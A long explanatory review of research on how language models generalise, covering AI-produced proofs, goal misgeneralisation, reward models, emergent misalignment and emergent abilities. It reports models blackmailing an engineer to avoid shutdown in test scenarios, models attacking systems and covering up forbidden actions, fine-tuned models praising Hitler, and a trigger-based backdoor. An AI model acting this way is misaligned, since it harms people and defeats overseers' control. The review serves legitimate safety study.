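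The idea of a base model's reach is not useful for long proofs, because a language model gives some probability to every possible text and so could in principle produce any proof. Suppose the base model gives each correct token of a 10,000-token proof a probability of 0.9. The chance of producing that exact text is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁸. Many other texts would prove the same theorem, but probably not nearly enough to make up for such low odds. If training lets the model write such a proof in an afternoon, whether the base model already had the ability is only a matter of definition.

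Two later studies found gains that the base model could not match. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that its base model could not solve however many attempts it had. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model a set of invented string operations, then rewarded it for applying two in a row. The model learned to handle new pairs and longer chains than it had practised. Ordinary next-token training on the same data did not have this effect, which may help explain why the models that Zhao and colleagues trained on letter puzzles could not combine their steps.

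*OMEGA* (2025), by Sun, Hu and colleagues, gives a less encouraging result for small models. It divides generalisation in mathematics into three kinds. Exploratory generalisation means using a known skill on a harder problem of the same type, such as counting rectangles in a figure with twelve corners after practising on figures with eight. Compositional generalisation means combining skills learned separately. Transformative generalisation means dropping a familiar method that no longer works well and finding a different one. After reinforcement learning, fairly small Qwen models improved clearly at exploratory generalisation, only a little at compositional and hardly at all at transformative.

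The results on combining skills may differ because the training rewarded different things. The OMEGA models were trained on each skill separately, whereas Yuan and colleagues rewarded their model for combining skills. When they rewarded only single operations, their model did not learn to chain them either. A model may need training in combining skills before it can combine ones it has never seen together.

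### Whether recombination is a limit

The skeptic's best reply to the results of 2026 is that the models had read about all the pieces and only put them together. This accurately describes the quasi-Riemann proof, which looks compositional by OMEGA's definitions, and to a large extent the Riemann proof as well. Whether it also describes a limit on the models' ability to generalise depends on how large the pieces are.

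Every formal proof is a recombination if it is broken into small enough pieces. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran several checks on the 17 million lines of Lean code and found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. All mathematics that can be written in Lean on the same basis is built from those axioms and a few rules of logic, so a system that could only recombine these pieces would not be meaningfully restricted. The proof as a whole appears nowhere in the literature. The objection that models only recombine known material therefore needs a level in between, such as named techniques, and a skeptic would have to choose that level before seeing the next proof. Otherwise the skeptic could call any success a recombination by choosing the level afterwards.

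Finding the right combination of named techniques takes more than recall. If a field has 1,000 standard techniques and a proof uses ten of them in order, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences. The specialists knew the same techniques, and Radziwiłł and Dunn had invented some of them, but nobody had found the combination. Whatever method the model used to find it had to work on a problem unlike those in its training data.

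Until November, skeptics could also reasonably ask whether AI was solving only those famous problems that happened to suit it, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it in advance as a sign of very capable AI. Yudkowsky also says that only a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035.

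A stronger version of the objection is that solving a problem someone else has posed is not the deepest kind of novelty. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis recalls that one of his best theorems took only a few pages to prove once he had the right preliminaries. He thinks the real innovation in mathematics lies in new definitions, which make hard things easy to see. People posed nearly all the problems that AI solved in 2026, in terms that people had defined, so the results are little evidence of whether a model can invent a concept that reorganises a field. But few human mathematicians ever invent such a concept, and nobody concludes that the others cannot generalise.

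One sign that an idea is new is that other people quickly find uses for it. In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to an Erdős conjecture about distances between points, and within a week mathematicians had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. If the technique had been easy to find in the literature, experts would probably have used it sooner. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects people to find many uses for the "clever new ideas" in the October papers once they understand them.

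Researchers could test generalisation directly by stopping the training data at some date and using problems that people solved later, as Epoch AI did with its one training method. They would not need to remove every trace of a technique from the data. With a few hundred such problems, they could rate how far each human solution departed from earlier work before any model tried the problems. If models can only recombine covered material, their success should fall to nearly zero on problems that needed something new, however much computing power they have. If they generalise more broadly, their success should fall gradually as the solutions depart further from earlier work, and rise again with better models. Only the developers can run this test on the strongest models, because only they control the training data.

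## How fine-tuned behaviour carries over to new situations

Developers fine-tune language models to behave in certain ways, such as being honest or declining dangerous requests. They can't cover every situation a model will meet, so they rely on the behaviour carrying over to new ones. If the training data fit more than one general behaviour, training on a narrow task could change how the model behaves in many other situations, in ways its developers didn't want. Researchers have tested this by training models on narrow data and measuring their behaviour in other situations.

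### Agents that kept their skill but pursued the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the term goal misgeneralisation for a failure in which an agent still acts competently in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. The classic example is the video-game agent that ran past the coin it had been trained to collect. An agent that got stuck or died would have lost its skill, which is a different failure.

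An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often, so its score can make this failure look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, reports that a standard agent picked up the moved coin about 59% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done better because it was better at dodging monsters and lava.

A little variety in training was enough to fix the problem in this game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. In another game, the wrong goal was harder to remove. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, so that going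 to the corner no longer always worked. The mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. A network can therefore keep a wrong rule even when the rule fails on some of its training data.

In a third test, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Both choices fit the training data, so the preference for colour over shape must have come from the network and its training method. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever goal is easier, but that does not predict whether colour or shape is easier for a given network.

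Researchers had foreseen failures of this kind, though. Hubinger had suggested the maze with the fixed cheese in 2020. A year earlier, Barnett had proposed a game in which an agent needs keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening them. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in this game where keys were scarce and tested it where they were plentiful. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

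### Reward models on unfamiliar instructions

Developers often train chatbots using a reward model, a network that scores responses. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned reward models to pick which of two responses follows an instruction better. For each of 69 pairs of instruction kinds, they trained the models on one kind and tested them on the other.

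In some pairs, the training and test tasks were very different. After fine-tuning on Python problems, Meta's LLaMA-30B picked the better answer to questions about US history 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models did much worse on pairs that tested whether they followed instructions or favoured traits that usually go with following them. In one set, the instruction forbids something but mentions a reward, such as $100, for doing it anyway, and the models often preferred the disobedient response. They also favoured accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones.

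The models had therefore not learned to judge whether a response follows instructions. Their choices looked more like those of the original model, meaning the response to which it assigned a higher probability as text. The fine-tuned LLaMA-30B matched the original model's choice on 70% of test examples but was right on only 66%. Clymer and colleagues suspect, on evidence they consider weak, that fine-tuning mostly picks up traits common in web text, such as sounding helpful or agreeable.

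The benchmark consists of 15 of the 69 pairs, chosen for variety and because ordinary fine-tuning did badly on them, so low scores are to be expected. The best of seven methods used the difference in the model's internal activity between good and bad responses. Even this method scored close to or below chance on 6 of the 15 pairs. Larger models did better on the pairs that were merely far apart, but on average they did no better on those designed to expose a wrong rule.

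### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow dataset can change its behaviour on almost any subject. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. Some answers called for the enslavement of humans, gave malicious advice or expressed admiration for Hitler. GPT-4o gave troubling answers about 20% of the time, according to Kowatek's *Researchers puzzled by AI that praises Nazis after training on insecure code*. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment. It is not directly related to emergent abilities, which concern model size.

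*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear in two control groups, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code framed as educational. Training on code, even flawed code, was therefore not enough to cause it. The context of the flawed code mattered too, presumably because a programmer who slips security holes into someone's work without a good reason is likely to be malicious. In another version, the training data contained insecure code only when the prompt included a trigger, and the model then behaved badly only when the trigger was present.

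Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on good advice in the same fields had no such effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the problem to the erosion of a model's safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also found strong misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training.

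The effect also appears in much smaller models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with downloadable weights on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to eight unrelated questions were misaligned. Models trained on good advice about the same topics gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time.

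Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on inputs unlike the training examples. After training on a few thousand pieces of flawed code, GPT-4o gave different answers about politics and money. The generalisation was very broad but patchy, since most of its answers stayed normal. Before publication, Betley and colleagues asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and the researchers rated the actual ones "highly surprising", according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. "Write insecure code" and "be malicious" both fit the training data, and few people had expected fine-tuning to favour the second.

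### Why the broad solution wins

Different narrow datasets change a model in nearly the same way. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, averaged a model's internal activity over misaligned answers and subtracted the average over aligned ones. The result is a vector a, which they compared with the vector b from a model trained on other data, using the cosine similarity

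a·b / (|a| |b|).

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It was above 0.8 for the vectors from models trained on different harmful datasets. Two random vectors in the 5,120-dimensional space of one of these models would typically score around 0.01.

Removing the vector found in one model also made models trained on other datasets behave well again, so the vector must play some part in causing the misaligned behaviour. The similarity between vectors would not show this on its own, because it could arise from misaligned answers resembling each other in style or content.

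To find the components behind emergent misalignment, Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. They ranked 368 attention heads by how far each pushed the model in its misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. When they replaced the output of each version's top five heads with that of the original model, misaligned answers fell from 39% to 23% for medicine, from 51% to 13% for finance and from 42% to 11% for sports. Replacing random heads in the same layers made little difference on average. The test used only nine prompts, and all three versions started from the same model, so they may share heads because of how that model was built.

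Wang and colleagues and Vetter and colleagues both tried to interpret these internal changes using sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a model's activity into many features, of which only a few are active at once. In GPT-4o, a feature that Wang and colleagues call a "toxic persona" controlled the effect most strongly. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. In one of the open models, strengthening a single feature produced up to 62% misaligned answers, more than any of the fine-tuning had.

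Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web pages for text that activates these features, and found many stories about villains and domination. The models had apparently learned such characters in pretraining, and fine-tuning made one of them more likely to appear. This fits Chollet's view of a model as a store of programs, because fine-tuning did not have to create the broad behaviour. But the form of the training data matters as well as the subject, because fine-tuning on the web pages themselves did not reliably cause misalignment, while fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model generated from the same material did.

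A model can learn to give bad medical advice and behave normally otherwise, but training does not find this solution by itself. Soligo and colleagues obtained it by minimising

loss on the bad advice + β·D,

where β is a constant and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's token probabilities on other subjects have moved from the original model's. Without this penalty, the general solution wins. They found that it reduces the training loss more for a given size of change to the weights, and that small disturbances do it less harm.

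The earlier model with two features shows how this could happen. Suppose that for every training example a general feature, "harmful intent", has the value 3 and a narrow one, "bad medical advice", has the value 1, and that the output should be 1. Gradient descent from zero gives weights of 0.3 and 0.1, so the general feature supplies 0.9 of the output. On a question outside medicine, where only the general feature is present, the output is still 0.9. The purely narrow solution needs weights of 0 and 1, a change more than three times as large. Pretraining determines how strong each feature is, so it can bias fine-tuning towards the general solution.

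This simple model is incomplete. It predicts that adding examples of good behaviour on other subjects would make the network learn the narrow solution, but when Soligo and colleagues mixed good advice in other fields with the bad medical advice, the network did not learn it.

### Training for good behaviour

If narrow training in bad behaviour can carry over to new situations, training in good behaviour might too. Anthropic tested this after finding that, in fictional scenarios, its own and other companies' models sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on various datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios.

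| Additional training data | Size (millions of tokens) | Misaligned behaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Scenarios like the test, where the AI behaves well | 30 | 15 |
| The same kind of scenarios, where the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 | 3 |
| More of these | 85 | 1 |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 | about 1 |

The AI resisted the temptation in every transcript of the second and third rows, so the large difference between the two rows comes from how it explained its choice. The last row is more surprising, because the AI in those conversations faces no dilemma and only advises a person who does. The subject is still close to the test, since in both cases someone could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight.

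The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of data preparation, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, only slightly less than with no additional training. The rewriting may have changed the answers' recommendations as well as their reasons, so this comparison is weaker evidence for the value of reasons than the one between the second and third rows.

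Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misaligned behaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in an older version of these audits. A developer who trains on scenarios close to the test may therefore hide a problem without solving it. Kutasov and colleagues see the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

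Another approach was to change the model's predictions about how AIs behave. Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers think that in unfamiliar situations the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. So they trained models on documents about the constitution and on invented stories of AIs behaving well. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

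### How much anyone can predict

Kutasov and colleagues correctly expected the constitution documents to work and gave their reasons in advance, but they were surprised that training on scenarios like the test had only a weak effect.

Trial runs on smaller models can help predict how a larger one will generalise. Clymer and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy across the 69 pairs correlated at 0.90 with the 30-billion model's, while a 3-billion model's correlated at 0.74. Looking inside a model during fine-tuning can also help, since the toxic persona feature sometimes revealed a problem before the model's answers did. But both methods require training a model before examining it. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether their explanations for the general solution can predict how a model will generalise.

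The results show that the inductive bias is systematic. Models from several companies took on much the same character whether they were fine-tuned on bad code, bad medical advice or bad financial advice. This supports the argument, made by critics of Soares and Yudkowsky, that training does not pick arbitrarily among the solutions that fit. It gives less support to the hope that training will favour the intended solution, because here it favoured a cartoonishly villainous character.

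The reasons given for a behaviour in training often changed the direction in which it generalised, as in Anthropic's experiments. Framing insecure code as educational prevented emergent misalignment altogether. In a related method, inoculation prompting, developers instruct a model to misbehave during training, and it then behaves better without the instruction. Soligo and colleagues call this surprisingly effective. Varying the training data has helped less consistently. It easily fixed the coin agent, but adding good advice on other subjects did not confine the harm from bad medical advice. When Anthropic's safety training included descriptions of tools that the tasks did not need, the model improved slightly faster on the blackmail test and similar tests.

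These methods have not solved the problem in practice. Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. These reports are compatible with the experiments from May, which measured average rates in a few scenarios. A fall in blackmail from 65% to 19% is good evidence that training on stories and documents carries over, but it still leaves blackmail in almost one case in five.

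## The claim of emergent abilities and the argument that they are a measurement effect

Developers can often forecast a large model's average loss from a series of small ones, but they can't tell from the average which tasks the model will be able to do. In 2022, researchers at Google and elsewhere reported that many abilities seemed to appear suddenly once models passed a certain size. A year later, three researchers at Stanford University argued that much of the suddenness came from how people scored the tests.

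### Abilities that large models have and small ones lack

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. As model size increases, scores on tests of such an ability stay near chance, sometimes over several orders of magnitude, and then rise well above it. Someone who had seen only the smaller models' scores would have predicted that larger models would fail too.

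Arithmetic is the best-known example. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, and *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports how accurately the models added three-digit numbers. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%.

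Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases. The table gives the size at which each ability first appeared in the model family named.

| Ability | Model family | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 |
| Solving word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 |
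| Answering exam questions on 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 |

The last case, Word in Context, is the strongest argument for taking flat curves seriously. Given one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested a different design. Google's PaLM kept the same general design and did better than guessing at 540 billion parameters. GPT-3's developers had mistaken a lack of scale for a flaw in the method, because nothing in the smaller models' scores suggested that a larger model would do better.

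The same ability can appear at different sizes in different models. At 62 billion parameters, PaLM scored above chance on 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice as large, scored near chance on those tasks. Wei and colleagues think better training data may be one reason. There was no clear pattern in which kinds of BIG-Bench task were emergent. Tasks labelled as arithmetic or mathematics were emergent less often than those on analogies or social reasoning.

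Wei and colleagues also considered whether scoring explained emergence. Exact-match scoring, which gives no credit for a partly correct answer, "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", they write. They checked six BIG-Bench tasks on which small LaMDA models scored close to chance. The models' loss on the correct answers was already falling at those sizes, so the models were improving in a way the scores did not show. Wei and colleagues still thought scoring was an incomplete explanation, since many emergent tasks are multiple choice and do not require a long answer. They also could not predict from the falling loss at what size the scores would rise.

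### Why sudden abilities would matter for safety

Developers can test a current model to judge whether the next one will be dangerous. If abilities grow gradually, a low score on a test of, say, planning a cyberattack gives some warning, because the score should rise before it becomes alarming. But if abilities appear suddenly, a score of zero at one size is little guide to how a model ten times larger will do. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, a 2023 overview, describes it as common for a model to fail consistently at a task and for a new one trained in the same way at five or ten times the scale to do well.

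Ganguli and colleagues worry about models whose loss is predictable but whose abilities are not. Because the loss is predictable, companies can be fairly sure that a larger model will be better, which encourages them to pay for one, but they cannot say in advance what it will be better at. It could have harmful abilities that no smaller model has. The researchers compare the loss to a seasonal average and an individual ability to the weather on a given day, which is much harder to predict.

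### How smooth improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the remark about exact-match scoring into a quantitative argument. They suppose that a model's loss per token on a task falls smoothly with its number of parameters N, for example as

loss = (N/c)^α,

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the correct token, so

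p = exp(−loss),

and p rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Now suppose that an answer is L tokens long and the test counts it only if every token is right. If each token is right with the same probability, independently of the others, the model's accuracy is about

pᴸ.

A test that counted wrong tokens instead would give an average of L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. The table compares the two kinds of score for three values of p.

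| Chance that each token is right | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected wrong tokens in a five-token answer | 2.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Chance that all five tokens are right | 3% | 33% | 77% |
| Chance that all twenty tokens are right | 0.0001% | 1% | 36% |

For a five-token answer, accuracy rises from almost zero to about three quarters as the model goes from getting half the tokens right to nearly all of them. For a twenty-token answer, the first two models both score close to zero, although the second makes far fewer token errors. The jump comes from raising the per-token accuracy, p, to a high power, and it looks later and steeper for longer answers.

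GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition show how much of a jump a measurement effect can explain. If an answer has three digits and the model gets each one right with the same probability p, accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to p of about 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93. This calculation is rough, since some sums have four digits and GPT-3's tokens do not match single digits. The largest model is still far better than the middle one, but the improvement no longer looks like a jump from near zero.

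The explanation is different for multiple-choice tests, because the answer is a single choice. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the usual score is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. If the probability of the correct option rises from 30% to 34% while that of the most likely wrong option falls from 32% to 30%, the score goes from 0 to 1. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete whose jump height grows steadily with training, but whose chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply once the jumps get close to one metre.

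### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the argument on arithmetic, using the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered to the public. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Under exact-match scoring, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped between the smaller models and the largest. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct the model's answer. By this measure, the models improved gradually with size. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula pᴸ predicts.

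Edit distance is a questionable measure of arithmetic, though. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. A model that answers 2724 may have only one token wrong, but it is off by 7,000. The claim of smoothness also rests on only four models. The two largest had 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold difference, and their scores cannot show whether improvement between those sizes was steady or sudden.

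For the second test, the researchers examined published results from BIG-Bench. If emergence were a property of models and tasks, it should appear under any reasonable way of scoring them. They calculated an "emergence score" that others had proposed,

(highest result − lowest result) / √(median of the squared steps between neighbouring model sizes),

with a minus sign if the lowest result came from a larger model than the highest. By this score, at most 5 of the 39 metrics in BIG-Bench showed possible emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

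The 92% would be better evidence if Schaeffer and colleagues had said how common the two metrics are in BIG-Bench as a whole. If those metrics also produced 92% of all the results there, emergence would be no more frequent under them than under other metrics. The emergence score is also a problem because, according to Berti and colleagues, the researchers counted a case as emergent only if its score exceeded 100, meaning the total change was more than 100 times the typical step. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, though most people would call the last step a jump.

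Schaeffer and colleagues also made a more direct comparison using Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were available. They took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probabilities the model gave and the right answer. The jumps disappeared. Unlike the count of metrics, this comparison controls for the task and the model. However, Berti and colleagues note that it covered only three tasks, and that one of them had not shown a jump before rescoring.

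In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues used strict metrics to try to produce sudden abilities in image networks, where none had been reported. They trained networks of different sizes to compress small photographs and rebuild them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of photographs rebuilt to within a fixed error jumped. They got similar curves from networks that classify handwritten characters when they counted a group of images as correct only if the network got every one right. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump where nothing sudden happened, but not that one did so in the language models, so the arithmetic and LaMDA results matter more.

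### Tests too small to detect low accuracy

A long flat stretch can also come from too few test questions. Suppose one model gets 25% of tokens right and a larger one gets 40%. On five-token answers, their accuracies are about 0.1% and 1%. On a test of 100 questions, the first has a 91% chance of getting none right, and the second has a 36% chance. Both could easily score zero, and a graph would then show no progress. With 10,000 questions, the first model would get about 10 right and the second about 100, so the difference would be obvious.

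Schaeffer and colleagues call this a lack of resolution. The smallest score above zero on a test of n questions is 1/n. For a 95% chance of at least one correct answer, a tester needs about three divided by the true accuracy, or 3,000 questions for an accuracy of 0.1%. When Schaeffer's team generated more arithmetic problems, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored above chance, and accuracy plotted on a logarithmic scale rose steadily with model size. Berti and colleagues object that such a scale hides the size of the last step. Accuracy still rose from under 10% for the smaller models to nearly 100% for the largest. But the results from the extra questions are evidence against a different claim, that the small models had no ability at all.

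Small multiple-choice tests have a similar weakness. LaMDA's results on logical arguments, one of the BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues call emergent, came from 32 questions. With four options per question, the standard error of a guesser's score is almost 8 percentage points, so a model truly 5 points above chance would be hard to tell from one that was guessing.

Noise can create apparent jumps as well as hide gradual progress. Schaeffer and colleagues note that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, so some combinations will look emergent by chance. They estimate about a million combinations, but their figures multiply to about 88,000. That is still enough to produce a few striking curves by chance, though chance can hardly explain a pattern that recurs in several model families.

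### Whether errors need to be independent

Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors on different tokens are not independent, but whether one mistake leads to another does not affect an exact-match score, because the first mistake already makes the answer wrong. When a model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, its chance of writing a particular answer is exactly the product of the chances of each token given the correct ones before it.

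Differences between questions matter more. Suppose a model gets every token right on half the questions and each token right with probability 0.6 on the other half. Its average per-token accuracy is 0.8, so the formula predicts 33% accuracy on five-token answers. But the model gets all of the first half right and about 8% of the second, or 54% overall. Averaging over easy and hard questions therefore tends to make accuracy rise more gently than pᴸ. If a real accuracy curve is as steep as the formula predicts even though the questions vary a lot in difficulty, something other than the metric is probably making it steeper.

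The assumption of a constant p is more doubtful for long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary pairing words with numbers and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Most models had almost perfect accuracy on the first step, but their accuracy on individual steps fell as the task went on. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier steps, the models made more mistakes of their own. This did not happen with models that reasoned before answering.

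A step can also become harder just because it belongs to a longer task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) compared the same first steps in tasks of two lengths, in four experiments with two open reasoning models. In every experiment, the models were less accurate on those steps when the whole task had twice as many steps. The main reason was that the prompts for longer tasks contained longer lists of data. A value of p measured on short tasks will therefore tend to overestimate performance on long ones.

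*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to whole jobs. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work (measured by the time a person would need), its success rate falls exponentially with the length of the job. The longest job it completes 80% of the time should then be about a third as long as the longest it completes half the time. Zhao proves that a curve of success against length cannot show whether the risk of failure is constant. The risk can appear to fall during a job only because some jobs are harder than others, and the easier ones make up more of the successes among long jobs.

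### Whether the loss on a task falls smoothly

The derivation assumes that p rises smoothly on the task, which scaling laws do not guarantee because they describe the average loss over a huge variety of text. If one token in 100,000 belongs to an addition problem and the loss on those tokens suddenly drops from 2 to 0, the average falls by only 0.00002, too little to show as a break in the curve. Ganguli and colleagues also point out that a model's performance on a single task can change quickly while its overall performance changes slowly.

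The evidence on particular tasks is mixed. The GPT-3 arithmetic results fit the assumption. In the six tasks that Wei and colleagues checked, the loss fell before the scores rose, but on the three that asked for a written answer, it also started to fall faster at about the model size where the scores rose. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a later reply to critics, Wei highlighted one of these three, converting text into or out of the phonetic alphabet. The loss on that task had a large kink, which an exact-match metric can't explain.

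Wei and colleagues also found that some scores jumped even when they awarded partial credit. This is weaker evidence, because several of these metrics still penalise errors heavily. BLEU, a standard measure for translations, takes the geometric mean of the shares of single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that match. If each word is right with probability p, those shares are roughly p, p², p³ and p⁴, so BLEU is roughly p^2.5. It therefore penalises errors less than exact match does on a long answer, but it still exaggerates improvement when p is high.

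Exact-match scoring also cannot explain a curve that first goes down. Since pᴸ always rises when p rises, a fall in accuracy means that the model's answers got worse in some way. Wei cites tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones over a range of sizes, until performance rose sharply. Similarly, writing out intermediate steps makes small models less accurate and large ones more accurate.

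*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal mechanisms, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergent abilities. Later work on in-context learning, loss thresholds and differences between random seeds offers other explanations for the rest.

### Why multiple-choice scores remain hard to predict

The hurdle analogy explains why the score on one multiple-choice question changes abruptly, but not why the average over a whole test should. If the questions vary in difficulty and flip from wrong to right at different model sizes, the average rises gradually. For the average to jump, many questions have to flip at about the same size. That could happen if they are equally hard, or if they all depend on one skill that the model acquires at that size. In the second case, the jump reflects a real change in the model.

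The three Stanford researchers later returned to such tests with a larger team in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). Using five families of models and twelve tests, they measured how closely the result on each question tracked the computing power used in training. On one science test, the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power for about 90% of questions. This share dropped to about 40% when they considered only the listed options and rescaled those options' probabilities to add up to 1. Scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered the share further.

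Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on how a model divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and there are three other options. If each of them gets 0.2, the model answers correctly, but if one gets the whole 0.6, it answers wrongly. A forecaster therefore also has to know how the probability of each wrong option will change, and that can vary by many orders of magnitude for the same probability of the correct answer. These shifts do not cancel out when averaged over questions.

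The 2024 results show that a score can be smooth and still hard to forecast, although the 2023 paper had used "smooth, continuous, predictable" almost as a single description. The Brier score, which had removed LaMDA's jumps in the earlier study, is an example. It is continuous, so a small change in the probabilities cannot cause a large change in the score, but it is still hard to forecast because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

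### Sharpness, unpredictability and the reality of the ability

The dispute mixes three claims about a new ability: that it exists, that it appeared suddenly, and that nobody could have predicted it. Almost nobody disputes the first. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) points out that both sides agree that large models can complete tasks that small ones can't. A GPT-3 model that gets 80% of sums right can add to at least that extent, whether its accuracy rose suddenly or gradually. The word "mirage" in the title of the 2023 paper refers to the apparent jump in ability.

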